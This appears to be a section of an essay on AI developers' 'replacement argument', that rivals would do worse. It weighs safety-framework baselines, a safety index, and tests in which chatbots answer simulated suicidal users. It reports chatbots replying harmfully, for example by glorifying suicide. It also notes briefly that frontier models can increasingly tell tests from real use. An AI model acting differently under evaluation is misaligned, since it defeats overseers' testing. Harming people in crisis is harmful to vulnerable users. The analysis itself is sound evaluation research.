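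The replacement argument depends on the baseline, which is whatever the analyst compares the new model with. Some companies now use their competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks did this explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals is one example. Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". On a literal reading, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

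A baseline that moves with the market also hides gradual increases. Suppose each new release makes some kind of harm 5% more likely than the release before it. After ten releases:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The risk has risen by 63%, though nobody approved an increase of more than 5%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that counting rivals' expected risks could make every company reckless. A fixed baseline avoids the problem. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the baseline for the threshold on new chemical and biological weapons is a hypothetical world with only the best models of 2023. But the policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to other documents.

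Comparing a developer with its rivals works particularly badly for present harms, because these harms add up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. That is a reasonable argument about a catastrophe that can happen only once. But if three chatbots each injure 1,000 people a year, fixing one can prevent 1,000 injuries a year, minus any injuries to users who switch to the other two. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that worsen people's mental health, where the harm grows with the number of people exposed.

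### Present conduct as evidence

The claim that a rival would do worse depends on a comparison between developers. Nobody can yet compare how they will handle models more powerful than today's, but they all sell products now, and how those products affect people is some of the best public evidence of which developers are careful. A critic who raises the harms a company's products cause now is therefore testing the company's argument, even if the company thinks the debate is about who should build future models.

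The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, and the index averaged them. Its section on current harms covers topics including safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, responses to serious incidents and military use.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much narrower test, in which an AI model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with publicly available chatbots. A second model, GPT-5.4, marked every harmful reply, such as one that glorified suicide or discouraged professional help. The last column of the table gives the share of conversations with at least five such marks.

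| Developer | Overall grade in the index | Grade for current harms | Chatbot tested in a suicidal crisis | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |
| OpenAI | C | C | GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| xAI | F | F | Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |

Each percentage comes from 120 conversations. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 12 conversations to 20, could be chance, but Grok had 99. Grok's rate also rose with the danger, from 65% when the simulated person was thinking about suicide to 100% when they were planning it, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10%. Grok usually recognised the crisis, so its main problem was how it responded. Even Claude gave at least one harmful reply in 46.7% of conversations.

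The users were simulated, in a Singaporean setting, and an OpenAI model judged the replies, including those from OpenAI's own models. The figures don't show how many real people were harmed. They do give some support to Anthropic's and OpenAI's claim that a rival would do worse, at least if the rival is xAI. The same argument fails for xAI, because its models did worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

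Another test complicates the ranking. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's side. Each conversation had a checklist of what a good reply should do, which three AI judges used to score the models. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88.4% of the weighted checklist, the median model 71.4% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, 41.2%. Meta made both Muse Spark and Llama, and the safety index gave it a D− for current harms. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the three judges, but a panel with entirely different judges put the models in almost the same order.

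The gaps between models on particular items matter more here than their ranking. The strongest model delivered 74.6% of what clinicians wanted for calming a crisis, against a median of 46.0%. For safety disclaimers, the figures were 84.6% and 8.3%. Rein and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' results probably don't reflect a limit on what anyone can build. If so, the developers of those models can't say that any replacement would have the same fault, because a model already in use has much less of it or none.

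A Chinese or open-weight replacement is not always worse. On current harms, the Future of Life Institute gave Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud a C−, a higher grade than Meta's. *CompanionSafe* (2026) reports that tests designed to draw unsafe replies from AI companions succeeded 3.8% to 40.6% of the time with closed models and 7.0% to 43.2% of the time with open ones. A developer that says its users would switch to something worse should specify which product it means.

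### When safeguards drive users away

The best evidence that users move to rival services comes from Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. Facing lawsuits over harm to young users, it stopped under-18s from chatting with them from 25 November 2025, as the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* reported. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found that small developers were recruiting Character.AI's users on Reddit. Dennis Colley, who launched a rival site in January, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". Another developer, Minh Luong, drew users from Character.AI communities to OpenCharacter, which reached 100,000 users. OpenCharacter let people bring their own open-weight models, including some without safety guardrails. Luong could read users' chats.

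This shows that some users moved to laxer products, but nobody has measured how many. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in 2024, so OpenCharacter's 100,000 would be about 0.5% of that number. The share of banned teenagers who moved could be much higher, because dozens of such apps exist, or lower, because many of OpenCharacter's users may be adults. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that people commonly asked for or recommended looser platforms after companies tightened their rules. But people who stop using chatbots altogether have little reason to post about it. One young user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quit a platform because it asked for a face check.

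An age check that keeps teenagers out of an app reduces harm if m × r is less than 1, where m is the share of them who move to other apps and r is how many times as harmful those apps are. If the other apps are twice as harmful, the check reduces harm only if fewer than half the teenagers move. The developer also has to count what teenagers lose. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) points out that Character.AI's ban ended a lot of creative play along with the dangerous conversations.

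A self-harm safeguard drives away far fewer people, because most users never notice it and a person who gets a crisis line's number can go on talking. Suppose it prevents 65% of the harm to users who stay, borrowing OpenAI's estimate of how far its 2025 update reduced bad answers. It still reduces harm overall if:

(1 − m) × 0.35 + m × r < 1

If r is 2, the developer could lose up to 39% of those users before the safeguard did more harm than good. The crisis test suggests rough values of r for particular companies. Character.AI's "Best Friend" character had five or more harmful marks in 85% of conversations, 8.5 times Claude's rate. If everyone who left Claude went there, losing 8% of users would cancel the safeguard's benefit. No alternative could score much worse than Grok on this measure, since the maximum is 100%, so xAI could lose about 75% of these users before the safeguard caused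 net harm.

So the fear of driving people away is most reasonable for careful developers and least reasonable for those with the worst records. The test counts conversations without measuring how bad each one gets, so r could be higher than these ratios suggest. Even so, only a very large loss of users would justify leaving out a safeguard that works.

A developer that withdraws a model but keeps its weights can move most users to another of its own models, as Anthropic did during the Fable 5 shutdown. Some users object strongly to such a change. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, the lack of an equivalent alternative made up 17.3% of the reasons people gave. They may have overstated this, but their answers give little support to the claim that a rival would completely replace the model. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), some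 people with AI companions praised Grok for having relatively few guardrails, though participants often disliked its manner.

Criminals may switch models more readily than people attached to an AI companion. But Williams and colleagues doubt that criminals always know which rival's model would help them, and note that switching from a closed model to an open one can take some effort. The consultant in Mali whom Anthropic banned already had other models running, but a ban could still delay a less prepared criminal.

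### Waiting until a known fault is fixed

Delaying the next release gives users even less reason to leave, since they keep the model they already have. Businesses often don't rush to buy the newest model, as the slow uptake of Fable 5 showed. A rival could cancel the benefit of a delay only by launching a comparable model in the meantime, with the same fault or a worse one, and winning over the users who would have encountered it. For sycophancy, which is easy to test for, the delay might be short enough that this risk hardly matters.

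OpenAI already accepts that a fault can delay a launch. Its Preparedness Framework says the company won't deploy a model with a high level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. The framework covers only the gravest risks, but the replacement argument doesn't explain why a known fault that injures people one at a time should never delay a release. Such a fault would justify a delay more easily than the gravest risks do, because each injury prevented matters even if a rival's model keeps injuring other people.

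Such rules can also weaken with little notice. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, includes a case where an instruction not to release a high-risk model became an instruction to deploy it with mitigations. The later version still required effective safeguards, but it made release the expected outcome.

### What deployment teaches

Developers have a better reply than the replacement argument when critics ask why they released a faulty product. Some faults come to light only after release, because real users do things that no laboratory thinks of. This is true, and it may be becoming more common. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), frontier models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes pre-release tests less reliable. OpenAI also learned a lot from its own traffic about how often people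 in distress turn to ChatGPT.

But learning from users doesn't require hundreds of millions of them. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 conversations is:

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A developer could get that many conversations from a small group of adult volunteers who know they are testing something. For a fault that appears once in a million conversations, the developer would need about three million, still far fewer than ChatGPT handles. The calculation assumes that someone recognises the fault when it appears, and slow harms such as dependence take months to show up however many people take part. Both limits are reasons to start small and watch for longer.

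Laboratories can also find more faults than they have tended to look for. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers pushed a Gemini model that could pass ordinary short tests. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often because the model encouraged whatever the person had said. A developer could reasonably have missed this in 2022. Once researchers have published a way to reproduce a fault with testers or simulated users, a developer can no longer say that only deployment will reveal it.

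A company also doesn't necessarily keep what it has learned. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 responded harmfully in 12% of its self-harm tests, GPT-5.1 in 44% and GPT-5.2 in 29%. The study seems to come from the maker of Ash, a mental health chatbot that scored 0.4%, so the maker would have an interest in the result, and GPT-5.5 did comparatively well in the later crisis test. Still, a developer that defends releasing models as a way to learn should publish the same measurement for each successive model. It should also show that it couldn't have found the fault before release, that it exposed no more people than necessary, and how long it took to fix the fault after the first reports. Developers of open-weight models can seldom make this defence because they generally don't see users' conversations.

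### Whether the revenue pays for safety

The other reply is that safety research at the frontier is expensive, and a company without products would have trouble paying for it. Anthropic argues that responsible developers who paused while others carried on would lose their ability to do this research. That may be a good reason not to close the company, but a critic who wants an age check or a better answer to a suicidal teenager is asking for much less than closure.

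For a particular safeguard, the company would have to show how much safety work the lost revenue would have bought. Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million a year in sales, and the company spends 10% of its revenue on safety. The safety budget falls by:

0.1 × $50 million = $5 million

Leaving the safeguard out is worthwhile only if that $5 million of research would prevent more harm than the safeguard would, and if the company couldn't find the money elsewhere. It could cut its marketing, for instance, or spend 11% of its revenue on safety. Companies don't publish the figures needed to check this. The sacrifices Amodei says Anthropic has made suggest that a developer can show some restraint and still succeed. The money argument also doesn't address what a company owes to people it has already injured.

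The replacement argument is weakest when the harmful feature itself brings in the money. X, for example, first responded to Grok's pictures by restricting the image tool to paying users. To defend that income as safety funding, xAI would have to point to the safety work it paid for. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.
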